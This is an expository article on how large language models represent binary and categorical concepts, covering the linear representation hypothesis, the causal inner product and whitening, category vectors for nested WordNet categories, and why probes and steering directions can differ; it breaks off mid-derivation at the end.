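# How language models represent categories and hierarchies: binary-feature directions, vectors and nested concepts

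## Concepts as directions, and why categories are a problem

A large language model converts text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and uses them to compute the next word. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the inner workings of these models, look for the parts of those vectors that match meanings people recognise, such as whether the text is French, whether the person in it is a woman, or whether the next word will name an animal. Much of their work starts from the linear representation hypothesis, that a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's vector space. If that holds, researchers can detect a concept by measuring how far a vector extends in that direction, and change it by moving the vector in the same direction.

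As early as 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors of a neural language model, the difference between "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between "man" and "woman". How well such regularities hold depends heavily on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on one collection of analogy problems but less than 30% on a larger one. The name "linear representation hypothesis" caught on much later. Lee and colleagues counted five papers that used it up to 2022 and 612 by December 2025. A substantial fraction of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method and don't test whether it is true.

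Representing a concept as a direction works for male versus female, because a line has two ends. It works much less well for dog, bird and mammal, which belong to nested categories with many members. Understanding exactly why requires looking at the two-valued case in some detail.

### From a context to the next token

A model's vocabulary consists of tokens, words or pieces of words that the model reads or outputs as one unit. LLaMA-2, a model from Meta, has 32,000 of them. For each token y the model stores a fixed unembedding vector γ(y). For the text so far, x, the model's layers produce a context vector λ(x), and the dot product λ(x)·γ(y) is the token's logit, its raw score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

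P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary.

The denominator is the same for all tokens, so it cancels when one compares two of them:

log [P("queen" | x) / P("king" | x)] = λ(x)·(γ("queen") − γ("king")).

If the right-hand side equals 2, "queen" is about 7.4 times as likely as "king". The relative probability of two words depends on the difference between their unembedding vectors, and most of the theory below relies on this fact.

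The context vectors and the unembedding vectors belong to two different spaces, which are easy to confuse because both have 4,096 dimensions in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. The context space contains a vector for every possible text, while the unembedding space has a fixed list of 32,000 vectors, one per token. The formula also limits the theory to the model's last layer, where the context vector is multiplied by the unembedding vectors. Lee and colleagues stress that proofs about this layer don't necessarily hold for earlier layers, although experiments often find the clearest linear structure in those earlier layers.

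### Two-valued concepts

By 2023, researchers used "linear representation" to mean at least three different things: that the differences between the vectors of paired words all point the same way, that a linear formula recovers a concept's probability from the context vector, or that adding a suitable vector to the context vector changes one concept and leaves the rest alone. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023; published at ICML 2024) defined each meaning and proved how the three are related in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*.

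Their starting point is the counterfactual pair: two tokens that differ in the concept and in nothing else. For the concept male⇒female the pairs include man/woman and king/queen, and the arrow gives the concept a sign. The concept has a direction v in the unembedding space if every such difference, γ("queen") − γ("king"), γ("woman") − γ("man") and so on, is a positive multiple of v. Substituting this into the log-odds formula gives

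log [P("queen" | x) / P("king" | x)] = α λ(x)·v, with α > 0.

All the pairs share the direction v, though the number α may vary from pair to pair. The same direction therefore determines how the context favors one word over the other, both for "king" and "queen" and for the French "roi" and "reine".

Park, Choe and Veitch define a concept direction as a vector in the space of contexts that, when added to a context vector, makes the concept more likely without changing the probability of any causally separable concept. Two concepts are causally separable if their values can occur in every combination. Sex and language qualify because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian do not, because they cannot vary independently.

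This definition does not fix the length of v. If v qualifies, so do 3v and v/100, which push in the same direction but more or less strongly. Leaving the length unspecified is not a problem for male versus female.

Park, Choe and Veitch tested the idea on LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, capital cities and translations. For each word pair expressing a concept, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs, then measured how well the left-out pair aligned with it, using 100,000 random word pairs for comparison. For 26 of the concepts, the left-out pairs aligned substantially better than the random ones. The exception was thing⇒part, as in "bus" and "seats". Steering also worked, at least in the examples they print. After "Long live the", the most likely next token was "king". A small push along male⇒female made "Queen" the most likely, and at the strongest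 push "king" had dropped out of the top five while "lady" and "woman" had entered.

These directions are estimated from small samples of word pairs, with 11 for male⇒female and four for pronoun⇒possessive. The samples are small partly because both words in a pair must be single tokens. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", for example, so the word has no unembedding vector of its own.

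### Choosing an inner product

Two vectors are orthogonal when their inner product is zero. The familiar inner product multiplies coordinates and adds up the results, but it is one of infinitely many, and training gives no reason to prefer it. Take any invertible matrix A and any constant vector β, and replace

γ(y) by Aγ(y) + β, and λ(x) by A⁻ᵀλ(x),

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. Every logit for a given text then shifts by the same amount, the softmax cancels the shift, and all probabilities stay as they were. Since the training objective depends on the vectors only through those probabilities, it cannot separate the old vectors from the new ones.

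Angles, however, do change. In two dimensions, let one concept's direction be (1, 0) and another's be (0, 1), so they are at right angles. A matrix A that leaves the first alone and sends the second to (1, 1) reduces the angle between them to 45 degrees without changing the model's behavior. So saying that two concepts in a model are orthogonal has no meaning until we specify an inner product.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) distinguish vectors added to an activation from vectors used to measure one. When an invertible matrix A is applied to the activations, the first kind transforms by A and the second by A⁻ᵀ. Software stores both as arrays of equal length, and researchers routinely compare them by angle, but that comparison also requires specifying an inner product.

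The proposal of Park, Choe and Veitch is to let meaning decide. They define a causal inner product as one under which causally separable concepts have orthogonal directions, so that male⇒female is at right angles to English⇒French. Finding it by checking concepts one at a time would take far too many concepts. They use a statistical shortcut instead: draw a word at random from the vocabulary, and learning that it is French says very little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. If one turns that observation into an assumption that the two measurements are uncorrelated, the covariance of the unembedding vectors supplies a candidate:

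⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v.

In practice it is easier to change the coordinates once and use the ordinary dot product from then on. This step is called whitening:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]), and ℓ(x) = Cov(γ)^(1/2) λ(x).

Here E[γ] is the average unembedding vector over the vocabulary. After the transformation, the token vectors have mean zero and identity covariance, so their spread is the same in every direction. If the result is a causal inner product, the direction that measures a concept is also the one that steers it, so the two spaces can be treated as one. Work on richer structures still starts from this transformed space, including *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026).

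Whitening is a reasonable choice, but not the only one consistent with the argument. An inner product in d dimensions has d(d+1)/2 free numbers, and orthogonality among d concepts fixes d(d−1)/2 of them. That leaves d, or 4,096 for LLaMA-2, and Park, Choe and Veitch acknowledge that they have no principle for setting the rest. The empirical evidence is mixed. On LLaMA-2, the ordinary inner product already makes most causally separable concepts roughly orthogonal, and whitening only improves on it. On Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, the ordinary inner product fails to reflect meaning, while the whitened one still does. More recently, three of the same researchers have moved towards a different foundation. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) argues that the natural geometry for vectors that define softmax distributions is information geometry, which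 compares vectors through the probability distributions they produce.

### Where categories break the scheme

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) set out to extend the idea of concepts as directions beyond pairs like king and queen. They use three terms. A binary contrast is a choice between two values, such as male versus female or mammal versus bird. A binary feature is a yes-or-no attribute, such as animal versus everything that is not an animal. A categorical concept is a variable with several exclusive values, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile; two-valued concepts are the simplest case.

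A contrast, such as mammal versus bird, is easy to confuse with a feature, such as mammal versus non-mammal. "Salmon" doesn't fit the contrast, since it is neither a mammal nor a bird, but it falls on the negative side of the feature, along with everything else that isn't a mammal, such as "Tuesday" or a comma.

The first problem is that the things outside a category are so varied. "King" and "queen" differ only in sex, but no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. One could subtract "dog" from "table", "oak" or "justice", but each difference would contain much besides animality, so there are no clean word pairs from which to estimate a direction. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that truthfulness also maps to no specific pair of tokens, and that a single pair can stand for several concepts at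 once. For example, "mouse" and "eagle" differ as mammal and bird, but also in size, in flight and as prey and predator.

Another problem is that a category can have more than two values. Presenting the work at a workshop in July 2024, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) wrote that "a linear direction can only encode a binary concept". Four classes of animal on one line would have to be in some order, perhaps with bird between mammal and fish, but the meanings of the words don't provide one. One could instead use a separate direction for each contrast, which makes six for four classes. But a step from mammal to bird followed by a step from bird to fish should equal a step from mammal to fish, and directions without lengths cannot express this. The sum of the two steps can point almost anywhere between them, depending on their lengths. Park and colleagues therefore look for a category vector,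 which has both a direction and a fixed length.

A model need not represent a concept with many values as a set of separate directions. Lee and colleagues list studies in which models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, which counts against the strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a single direction. How much it counts against it depends on what "linear" means, since a circle lies in a plane and, as Yao and colleagues point out, a feature can be linear without being one-dimensional. Days and months repeat in a cycle, unlike kinds of animal, so the circle is more a reason for caution about categories in general than an alternative account of how models represent mammals and birds.

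Nesting causes the most serious problem, because it undermines the list of concepts that should stay unchanged when another concept changes. Causal separability requires every combination of values to be possible, but a dog that is not a mammal cannot exist. Dog, mammal and animal therefore cannot vary independently, so the original definition does not specify how their directions should relate, and the causal inner product does not require any of them to be orthogonal. Requiring a push towards "animal" to leave "mammal" unchanged would not work either, because mammals are animals, and one would expect them to become more likely if animals as a whole did.

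Park and colleagues fix the definition by weakening its requirement. They associate each value with the set of tokens that have the attribute, and call one value subordinate to another when its set is contained in the other's. For example, "dog" is subordinate to "mammal". Moving a representation towards "animal" may then make both mammals and birds more likely, but it must not change their relative probability. If it did, the direction would be a mix of "animal" and "mammal". They show that this requirement implies a testable prediction, that certain differences between nested category vectors are at right angles.

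Several earlier groups thought standard Euclidean vectors were poorly suited to hierarchical relations, so they designed representations specifically for them. Lee and colleagues list embeddings that encode which of two terms includes the other, embeddings that treat each concept as a box, and embeddings in hyperbolic space, where a tree fits into fewer dimensions. Experiments are needed to find out whether a language model that nobody designed around a taxonomy ends up with a usable representation of one in Euclidean space.

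Testing how language models represent hierarchies requires a large set of nested categories. George Miller's group at Princeton University began building one such database, WordNet, in 1985. It groups English words with similar meanings into sets called synsets and links these by the relation "is a kind of". One path runs from dog through canine, carnivore and mammal to animal. Park and colleagues treat each synset as an attribute and assign it the words of all the synsets below it, so "dog" counts as both a mammal word and an animal word.

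Five kinds of evidence bear on whether yes-or-no directions, such as animal versus non-animal, can represent a whole tree of categories once they have lengths. The most direct evidence comes from measurements on the unembedding vectors of Gemma and LLaMA. Control experiments repeat those measurements with meaningless categories. These controls matter because Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, challenge the interpretation that the observed right angles reflect meaning. Statistics of which words occur together in text may explain where this geometry comes from. Studies of hidden layers, some of which intervene on the model's computation, extend the evidence beyond the last layer, to which the theory applies. Sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary,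 show which features emerge when no one supplies the categories in advance.

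## A concept direction is not a probability

All five kinds of evidence concern vectors such as the one for "animal". That vector is easy to confuse with the probability that the next word names an animal, or with the probability that the next word is "dog", given that it names an animal. After "At the zoo we saw a", the first probability is high and the second is low. Both probabilities change with the preceding text, whereas the vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher can add to any context vector.

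An imaginary model with a five-word vocabulary illustrates the difference. A token's weight is the exponential of its logit, and its probability is its weight divided by the total weight. After the text "I have a", the weights are dog 4, cat 2, robin 2, oak 6 and car 6. The total is 20 and the three animals have 8 of it, so P(animal) is 0.40. "Dog" has half of the animals' weight, so P(dog | animal) is 0.50.

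### The log-odds of a category

For two single tokens, the log-odds are the dot product of the context vector with a fixed difference of token vectors. A category has many tokens, and their weights have to be added up before one takes the logarithm. With ℓ for the context vector and g(y) for the vector of token y, both after whitening, the log-odds are

log [P(animal | ℓ) / P(not animal | ℓ)] = log Σ exp(ℓ·g(y)) − log Σ exp(ℓ·g(y′)),

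where y runs over the animal tokens and y′ over all the others. If each side had only one token, the logarithm would undo the exponential and leave a linear formula. With several tokens on a side it can't, and the log-odds of a category are in general not a linear function of the context vector.

The departure from linearity can be large in the five-word model. Along one possible direction, each unit step multiplies the weight of "dog" by 8 and the weights of "cat" and "robin" by 2, and leaves "oak" and "car" unchanged. Over four steps, starting one step before the weights given above, the log-odds of "animal" rise by 1.16, 1.61, 1.92 and 2.03, whereas a linear function would rise by the same amount each time. The increase per step grows from little more than log 2 (0.69) far back along this line, where "cat" and "robin" have most of the animal weight, to almost log 8 (2.08) far ahead, where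 "dog" has nearly all of it.

Calculus gives the general pattern. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues use the fact that the gradient of the logarithm of the softmax denominator is the average token vector, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The same rule applies to each of the two sums above, so the gradient of the log-odds is

E[g(y) | animal, ℓ] − E[g(y) | not animal, ℓ],

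the average animal vector minus the average non-animal vector. These averages depend on the context. After a sentence about a farm, "cow" and "pig" dominate the first one, and after a sentence about an aquarium "shark" and "eel" do. The direction that raises P(animal) fastest therefore differs between the two sentences, and no fixed vector can be that direction everywhere.

Something similar seems to hold deeper inside models. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the summed probability of the concept's tokens, which for "animal" would be P(animal). They found that in the hidden layers of four models, the direction that most promotes a concept varies substantially from context to context. This doesn't rule out a fixed animal vector, because such a vector has to meet a different condition and doesn't have to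 be the fastest way to raise P(animal).

### What the animal vector has to do

In the definition that Park and colleagues give for categories, a vector v is a linear representation of the feature "animal" if, for every context ℓ and every α > 0,

P(animal | ℓ + αv) > P(animal | ℓ), and

P(Z | ℓ + αv) = P(Z | ℓ) for every concept Z that is causally separable from "animal" or subordinate to it.

This definition adds subordinate concepts to the earlier one. They include every choice within the category, such as dog versus cat. They also include choices outside it, such as oak versus car, because "not animal" is one of the feature's two values.

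In the second line, the probability that has to stay the same is P(mammal | mammal or bird), since the overall probability of a mammal has to rise along with P(animal). Park and colleagues use the condition in this form in their proof.

The same goes for causally separable concepts such as language. Suppose the weights are dog 4, chien 4, car 9 and voiture 1. Multiplying both animal words by 4 leaves the ratio within each translation pair unchanged, but the overall probability of a French word rises from 0.28 to 0.40, because French has a larger share of the weight among the animal words than among the others. In their 2024 paper on two-valued concepts, Park and colleagues state a narrower result, which holds in this example, that interventions leave unchanged the probability of one member of a pair given that the output is one of the two. Three of them have since criticised reliance on comparisons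 within pairs, noting in the softmax paper that "logit differences are not probabilities".

The table shows what two different pushes do to the weights in the five-word model.

| Push | dog | cat | robin | oak | car | P(animal) | P(dog given animal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| All animals × 4 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Dog × 8, other animals × 2 | 32 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

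An animal direction must raise P(animal), but that alone is not sufficient. Multiplying the unnormalized probabilities of all animal words by 4 satisfies the definition. Multiplying "dog" by 8 and the other animals by 2 raises P(animal) slightly more, so a researcher who looked only at P(animal) would prefer it. But it also makes "dog" eight times as likely as "cat", up from twice as likely, because its direction mixes "animal" with "dog".

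Dividing the weight of "car" by 6 raises P(animal) to 0.53 without changing the weights of the animals, so P(dog | animal) stays at 0.50. This push also fails, because it changes the odds of oak versus car.

### Why every animal has the same dot product

The definition mentions only probabilities, but it has a strong consequence for the token vectors. Adding αv to the context vector multiplies the weight of each token y by exp(α v·g(y)). The ratio of "dog" to "cat" therefore changes by the factor

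exp(α [v·g("dog") − v·g("cat")]).

Dog versus cat is a choice within animals, so this factor must equal 1, which happens only if the two dot products are equal. The same argument works for any two animals, so all animal tokens have the same dot product with v. It also works for any two non-animals, so "oak", "car", "Tuesday" and the comma share a single value too. P(animal) has to rise, so the animals' value must be larger than the non-animals' value by some amount b.

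The common value of the non-animals can be set to zero. Adding the same constant vector to every token vector changes no probability, as with the shift β in the discussion of inner products, so one can choose the origin of the token space to suit. Park and colleagues then obtain their theorem on magnitudes. For a direction v of length one,

v·g(y) = b if y is an animal, and v·g(y) = 0 if it is not, with b > 0.

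For their conference talk, Park and colleagues drew the theorem as a line, with "flower" and "car" together at one point and "tiger" and "dog" together at another.

Each category could in principle need its own origin. The proof avoids this by assuming that there are as many categories with linearly independent directions as the space has dimensions. Setting the non-members' value to zero for each of these categories gives a system of linear equations with exactly one solution, which serves as the origin for all of them. In experiments, Park and colleagues instead use the average token vector as the origin, which moves the non-members' value only slightly away from zero when the category is small. If 1% of the vocabulary were animals, for example, the non-animals would be at −0.01b.

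Conversely, if all animals have dot product b with v and everything else has zero, adding αv multiplies every animal's weight by exp(αb) and leaves the other weights unchanged. This multiplies the odds of "animal" by the same factor in any context, so the log-odds are linear along this direction, though not in general. The probability is still not linear, and even with this ideal vector, its change depends on its starting value. Multiplying the odds by 4 raises P(animal) from 0.40 to 0.73, but from 0.01 to only 0.04 and from 0.95 to 0.99.

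### From a direction to a vector

The number b gives a category a length, which a direction such as male versus female lacks. Park and colleagues define the category vector as the direction v scaled to length b. Its dot product with each animal token is then b², which is also its own squared length. The projection of any animal token onto the line through the category vector therefore ends at the vector's tip, while the projection of a non-animal token ends at the origin. Dividing a token's dot product by b² gives a score of 1 for members and 0 for everything else, so categories with vectors of different lengths can be compared easily.

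It is tempting to read the length as a measure of how strongly the model represents the concept. In the exact version of the theory it measures something more mundane. After whitening, the dot products of all tokens with any direction of length one have variance 1. If a share f of the tokens has dot product b and the rest have zero, that variance is b²f(1 − f), so

b = 1 / √(f(1 − f)).

A category that covers 1% of the vocabulary would have a vector of length about 10, and one that covers 0.1% would have a vector of length about 32. Small categories have long vectors because few tokens account for all of the variance along that direction. Real vectors can differ from what the formula predicts, since real tokens don't have exactly equal dot products. Still, the formula gives a reason to expect the vector for "mammal" to be longer than the one for "animal", based on category size alone.

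Once category vectors have definite lengths, the difference between any two is also a definite vector, so the step from category A to category B plus the step from B to C equals the step from A to C.

### Which factor each vector moves

Every dog is a mammal and every mammal is an animal, so the chain rule of probability gives

P(dog) = P(animal) × P(mammal | animal) × P(dog | mammal).

In the five-word model, P(dog) = P(animal) × P(mammal | animal) × P(dog | mammal) = 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.20. The animal vector should change only P(animal). The mammal vector should leave P(dog | mammal) unchanged, but it changes both of the other factors, because making mammals more likely also makes animals more likely. Changing only P(mammal | animal) requires the difference between the child and parent vectors, "mammal" minus "animal".

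Suppose that adding a certain multiple of the animal vector doubles the weight of every animal, and adding the same multiple of the mammal vector quadruples the weight of every mammal. Adding that multiple of the mammal vector and subtracting that multiple of the animal vector then doubles the weights of dog and cat and halves the weight of robin.

| Vector added | P(animal) | P(mammal given animal) | P(dog given mammal) | P(dog) |
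|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Animal | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Mammal | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Mammal minus animal | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

In the last row, the difference raises P(animal) from 0.40 to 0.52, even though it was supposed to concern only the choice among animals. If the weights had been dog 1, cat 1 and robin 6, with the same total of 12 for oak and car, the same vector would have lowered P(animal) from 0.40 to 0.37.

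No other vector would avoid this. Suppose a vector multiplies the weight of mammals by m and the weight of other animals by r, both relative to non-animals, and that mammals start with a share p of the animal weight. The total animal weight changes by a factor of mp + r(1 − p). P(animal) stays the same in every context only if this factor equals 1 for every p, which requires m = r = 1. But then the vector doesn't change the odds of mammal versus bird either. Adding or subtracting some of the animal vector can cancel the effect in a given context, but the right amount depends on p.

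The correspondence between vectors and factors is therefore asymmetric. Moving a broad category leaves the conditional probabilities of the narrower choices within it unchanged, while moving a narrow choice generally changes the probability of the broader category. This is compatible with the definition, which requires only that concepts subordinate to or causally separable from the target stay unchanged. "Animal" is neither subordinate to nor causally separable from the contrast between mammals and other animals. The child-parent difference is therefore suitable for controlling P(mammal | animal) only when changes in P(animal) are acceptable.

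### Why a good probe can fail

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts from a model's vectors whether a concept is present. To build one for "animal", a researcher collects many context vectors, labels each by whether the next word names an animal, and fits a direction whose dot product with the context vectors separates the two groups. This procedure does not test the effect of adding that direction to a context vector.

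The probe can be perfect even when the requirement fails. Suppose all the contexts in the sample lie along the line from the earlier example, on which "dog" grows by a factor of 8 whenever "cat" and "robin" grow by a factor of 2. This could happen if the texts were mostly about pets and varied in how strongly they suggested one. Ordering the contexts by their position along the line would then rank them all correctly by P(animal), but the line's direction is the mixture of "animal" and "dog" that the definition rules out.

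Park and colleagues describe the same problem using language and sex. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could use maleness as a clue, because doing so would improve its predictions. The difference between the vectors of "king" and "roi" does not depend on which texts a researcher collected. They suggest that, in that sense, a direction taken from the token vectors is an ideal version of the probe.

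Conversely, a perfect animal vector can make a poor probe. The theory predicts that the vector for dog versus cat is at right angles to the animal vector, so moving a context along the dog-versus-cat vector doesn't change its dot product with the animal vector. But if the move multiplies "dog" by 8 and divides "cat" by 8, P(animal) rises from 0.40 to 0.74. A probe that reads only the animal vector can't distinguish the two contexts, although an animal is almost twice as likely in the second.

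Experiments on hidden layers suggest that the gap between detecting a concept and changing it also occurs in practice. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment in three models. The directions ranged from the mean difference to a discriminant. The mean difference runs from the average vector of texts without the concept to the average vector of texts with it. The discriminant starts from the mean difference and tilts it away from directions in which texts of the same class vary a lot. They held the side effect on unrelated text equal, so that no direction could do better just by disturbing the model more.

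The best probes lay near the discriminant end. Given one text with the concept and one without, they scored the text with the concept higher 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the mean difference. For truthfulness, however, adding the best probe to the model's vectors had 21–64% of the effect of adding the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, so good probes do not always steer poorly. The experiment used hidden layers and concepts without subcategories, so it is evidence about probes in general and not about animals.

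Shafran and Geva's results suggest why a probe's detection accuracy is a poor guide to how well it steers a model. They found that model outputs are sensitive to only a small set of directions in the hidden layers, and that probes often point largely outside it. When they restricted the probes to that set, steering improved by 17–118% depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell by only 3%. If a probe's direction can change that much with so little effect on detection, high accuracy does little to identify the direction that controls the concept.

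Park and colleagues estimate category vectors by applying a kind of discriminant to the fixed vectors of tokens, whereas a probe separates contexts. They look for a direction in which all members of a category have nearly the same dot product, as the theorem on magnitudes requires. This explains why they use a discriminant despite these results. Reducing the variation within a class makes a context probe more accurate, but for token vectors it is part of that requirement.

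### The objection that every member is equally an animal

The theorem implies that "cat", "dog", "oyster", "bat" and "mouse" all belong to the animal category to exactly the same degree. This seems wrong, because some animals come to mind more readily than others, people may hesitate over sponges and corals, and many words name animals only in some contexts. A model has one output vector for the token "bat", whether the text is about caves or baseball, and the set of animal tokens must either include "bat" or leave it out.

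Part of the objection misunderstands what the theorem makes equal. Animal tokens respond equally to a push along the animal vector, but they needn't be equally probable or typical. Whatever distinguishes an oyster from a dog can lie in the many directions at right angles to that vector. Ambiguous words are harder to explain. After "He swung the", a push towards "animal" would have to raise the probability of "bat" by the same factor as that of "dog", even though "bat" would mean a wooden club there.

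Park and colleagues accept that the exact result is an idealisation. They think training is unlikely to find such a representation, and expect the dot products of members to scatter around b and those of non-members around zero, with a spread that is small compared with b. The size of Gemma-2B supports this view. The model has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, so an exact animal vector would have to satisfy about 256,000 equations with 2,048 adjustable numbers. No solution would exist unless training had arranged the tokens very precisely. Measured projections in Gemma do scatter around their predicted values.

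This reply makes the theory more believable but harder to refute, since "small" has no numerical definition. One way to judge a spread is by how much it affects choices that should stay fixed. Suppose the dot products of "dog" and "cat" differ by a tenth of b. A push that multiplies the weight of a typical animal by 4 then changes the ratio of "dog" to "cat" by a factor of 4^0.1, or about 15%, which seems tolerable. A push that multiplies the typical animal's weight by 100 changes the ratio by 58%. The definition requires the ratio to stay fixed for pushes of every size, but an approximate vector keeps it approximately fixed only for moderate ones.

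## What a linear model predicts for nested categories

Category vectors have lengths as well as directions. In the theory of Park and colleagues, the vector for a subcategory is the vector for its parent category plus another vector at right angles to the parent's. The vector for "mammal" is therefore not parallel to the vector for "animal", even though every mammal is an animal. Nor are the two at right angles, unlike the directions of causally separable concepts.

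In the formulas below, a category's name in italics stands for its category vector. The prediction for mammals is

*mammal* = *animal* + (*mammal* − *animal*), with *animal* · (*mammal* − *animal*) = 0.

The equation on the left is true of any two vectors. The prediction is the one on the right.

### Why the vectors are neither parallel nor orthogonal

The *dog* vector cannot be parallel to the *animal* vector. If it were, adding it to a context vector would favor all animals equally. In the five-word model, multiplying every animal's weight by 4 raises P(dog) from 0.20 to 0.36, but it also raises P(cat) from 0.10 to 0.18. This changes the odds of "cat" versus "oak", which a dog vector must by definition leave unchanged because neither is a dog.

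After whitening, the same vector should both steer a concept and measure it. Suppose that *dog* were at right angles to *animal*. Then even a strong push along *dog* would not change the context's dot product with *animal*, which is the measurement for "animal". The dog vector would also lack a component along *animal* that all dog tokens share, since each of them has the same positive dot product with *animal* as every other animal token.

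The projection of any dog token onto the line through *animal* is the vector *animal* itself. The theory predicts the same projection for the vector *dog*, so everything that distinguishes dogs from other animals is perpendicular to that line. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) builds an image classifier on this condition, which it explains as the idea that making a concept more specific should not interfere with the coarser concept.

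### An example in three dimensions

Place the dog tokens at (1, 1, 0), the robin tokens at (1, −1, 0) and "oak" at (0, 0, 1). A category vector must have the same dot product with every member, equal to its own squared length, and a dot product of zero with everything else. These conditions give

*mammal* = (1, 1, 0), *bird* = (1, −1, 0), *animal* = (1, 0, 0).

For example, *mammal* has a dot product of 2 with the dog tokens, equal to *mammal*'s squared length, and 0 with robin and oak. *Animal* has a dot product of 1 with both dog and robin, and 0 with oak.

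The child-parent difference, *mammal* − *animal* = (0, 1, 0), is at right angles to *animal*. The angle between *mammal* and *animal* themselves is 45 degrees, because their dot product is 1 and their lengths are √2 and 1, which gives a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.71. When Park and colleagues write in a figure caption that "hierarchy is encoded as orthogonality", they mean that the parent vector is at right angles to the child-parent difference, though the phrase is easy to misread as describing the parent and child vectors.

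Multiplying *animal*, *mammal* or their difference by log 2 and adding the result to the context vector changes the weights of dog, robin and oak just as the three vectors in the previous section did.

*Plant* is (0, 0, 1). The example can also include a broader category, "organism", which covers all three kinds of token. The only vector that meets the conditions for "organism" is (½, 0, ½), which has a dot product of ½ with each kind of token and a squared length of ½. A token that doesn't name an organism, such as "car", is at the origin.

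### The four right angles

Park and colleagues presented four orthogonality relations at the ICLR conference in April 2025. The table lists each relation with an example and a check in the coordinates above.

| What is at right angles | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A parent and a child-parent difference | *animal* and *mammal* − *animal* | (1, 0, 0) · (0, 1, 0) = 0 |
| A parent and a contrast between two of its children | *animal* and *bird* − *mammal* | (1, 0, 0) · (0, −2, 0) = 0 |
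| A contrast between parents and a contrast between children of one of them | *animal* − *plant* and *bird* − *mammal* | (1, 0, −1) · (0, −2, 0) = 0 |
| Successive differences down a chain | *animal* − *organism* and *mammal* − *animal* | (½, 0, −½) · (0, 1, 0) = 0 |

The 2024 preprint numbers its theorems differently and lists five relations. The extra relation, which Park and colleagues later moved into a separate corollary, is that the difference *bird* − *mammal* is a valid direction for the contrast between mammals and birds. This difference has a positive dot product with all birds, a negative one with all mammals and zero with everything else, so adding it shifts probability from mammals to birds without changing the relative probabilities within either group.

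The proof that *animal* is at right angles to *mammal* − *animal* begins in the same way. With b for the length of *animal* and c for the length of *mammal*, the difference has dot product

- c² − b² with every mammal,
- −b² with every other animal,
- 0 with everything that is not an animal.

Adding the difference therefore changes the odds of mammals versus other animals but does not affect choices within any of the three groups, so the difference is the direction for the contrast "other animal versus mammal". This contrast is a choice within animals, so adding the *animal* vector must not affect it. Park and colleagues conclude that the two vectors are orthogonal "by the property of the causal inner product".

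Two of the remaining relations can be derived with arithmetic alone. If *animal* has dot product zero with both *mammal* − *animal* and *bird* − *animal*, subtracting one equation from the other shows that it also has dot product zero with *bird* − *mammal*. For the chain, the parent relation holds for any two nested categories, even those that skip a level, such as organism and mammal. The dot products of *organism* with *animal* and with *mammal* therefore both equal the squared length of *organism*, so *organism* has dot product zero with *mammal* − *animal*. Since *animal* does too, *animal* − *organism* also has dot product zero with *mammal* − *animal*. Park and colleagues reach the same result through Pythagoras' theorem.

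The proof for the contrast between parents, *animal* − *plant*, uses the causal inner product again. *Animal* is already orthogonal to *bird* − *mammal*, so it remains to show that *plant* is too. Mammals and birds are both non-plants, so moving towards *plant* must not change the choice between them, and under the causal inner product this makes *plant* orthogonal to *bird* − *mammal*. Since both parent vectors are orthogonal to *bird* − *mammal*, their difference is as well.

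### Where the right angles come from

Most of this argument uses only probabilities. It uses the inner product to go from "a push along *animal* doesn't change this choice" to "the two vectors are at right angles", and the whole result depends on that step.

A change of coordinates shows this dependence. Suppose we add the first coordinate of every token vector in the example to its second. Dog moves to (1, 2, 0), robin moves to (1, 0, 0) and oak stays at (0, 0, 1). If the context vectors change to compensate, all probabilities remain the same. Solving the conditions for category vectors again gives *animal* = (1, 0, 0) and *mammal* = (0, 2, 0). These two vectors are orthogonal, and the angle between *animal* and *mammal* − *animal* is about 117 degrees. We therefore cannot choose between this answer and the theory's from the model's behavior alone.

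The causal inner product selects the original coordinates, but Park and colleagues defined it only in terms of causally separable concepts. Their proof that the same vector then steers and measures a concept also requires enough such concepts to span the space. "Animal" and "other animal versus mammal" are not causally separable, because no mammal is a non-animal. The proof for hierarchies extends the property to subordinate concepts without a separate derivation.

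Whitening can fill most of this gap. Take a category with an exact vector v of length b that covers a share f of the vocabulary. After whitening, the covariance between the token vectors g(y) and their dot products v·g(y) is v itself. Since the dot product is b² for members and zero for everything else, the same covariance also equals b²f(1 − f) times the average member minus the average non-member. By the earlier formula for b, the factor b²f(1 − f) equals 1. Therefore

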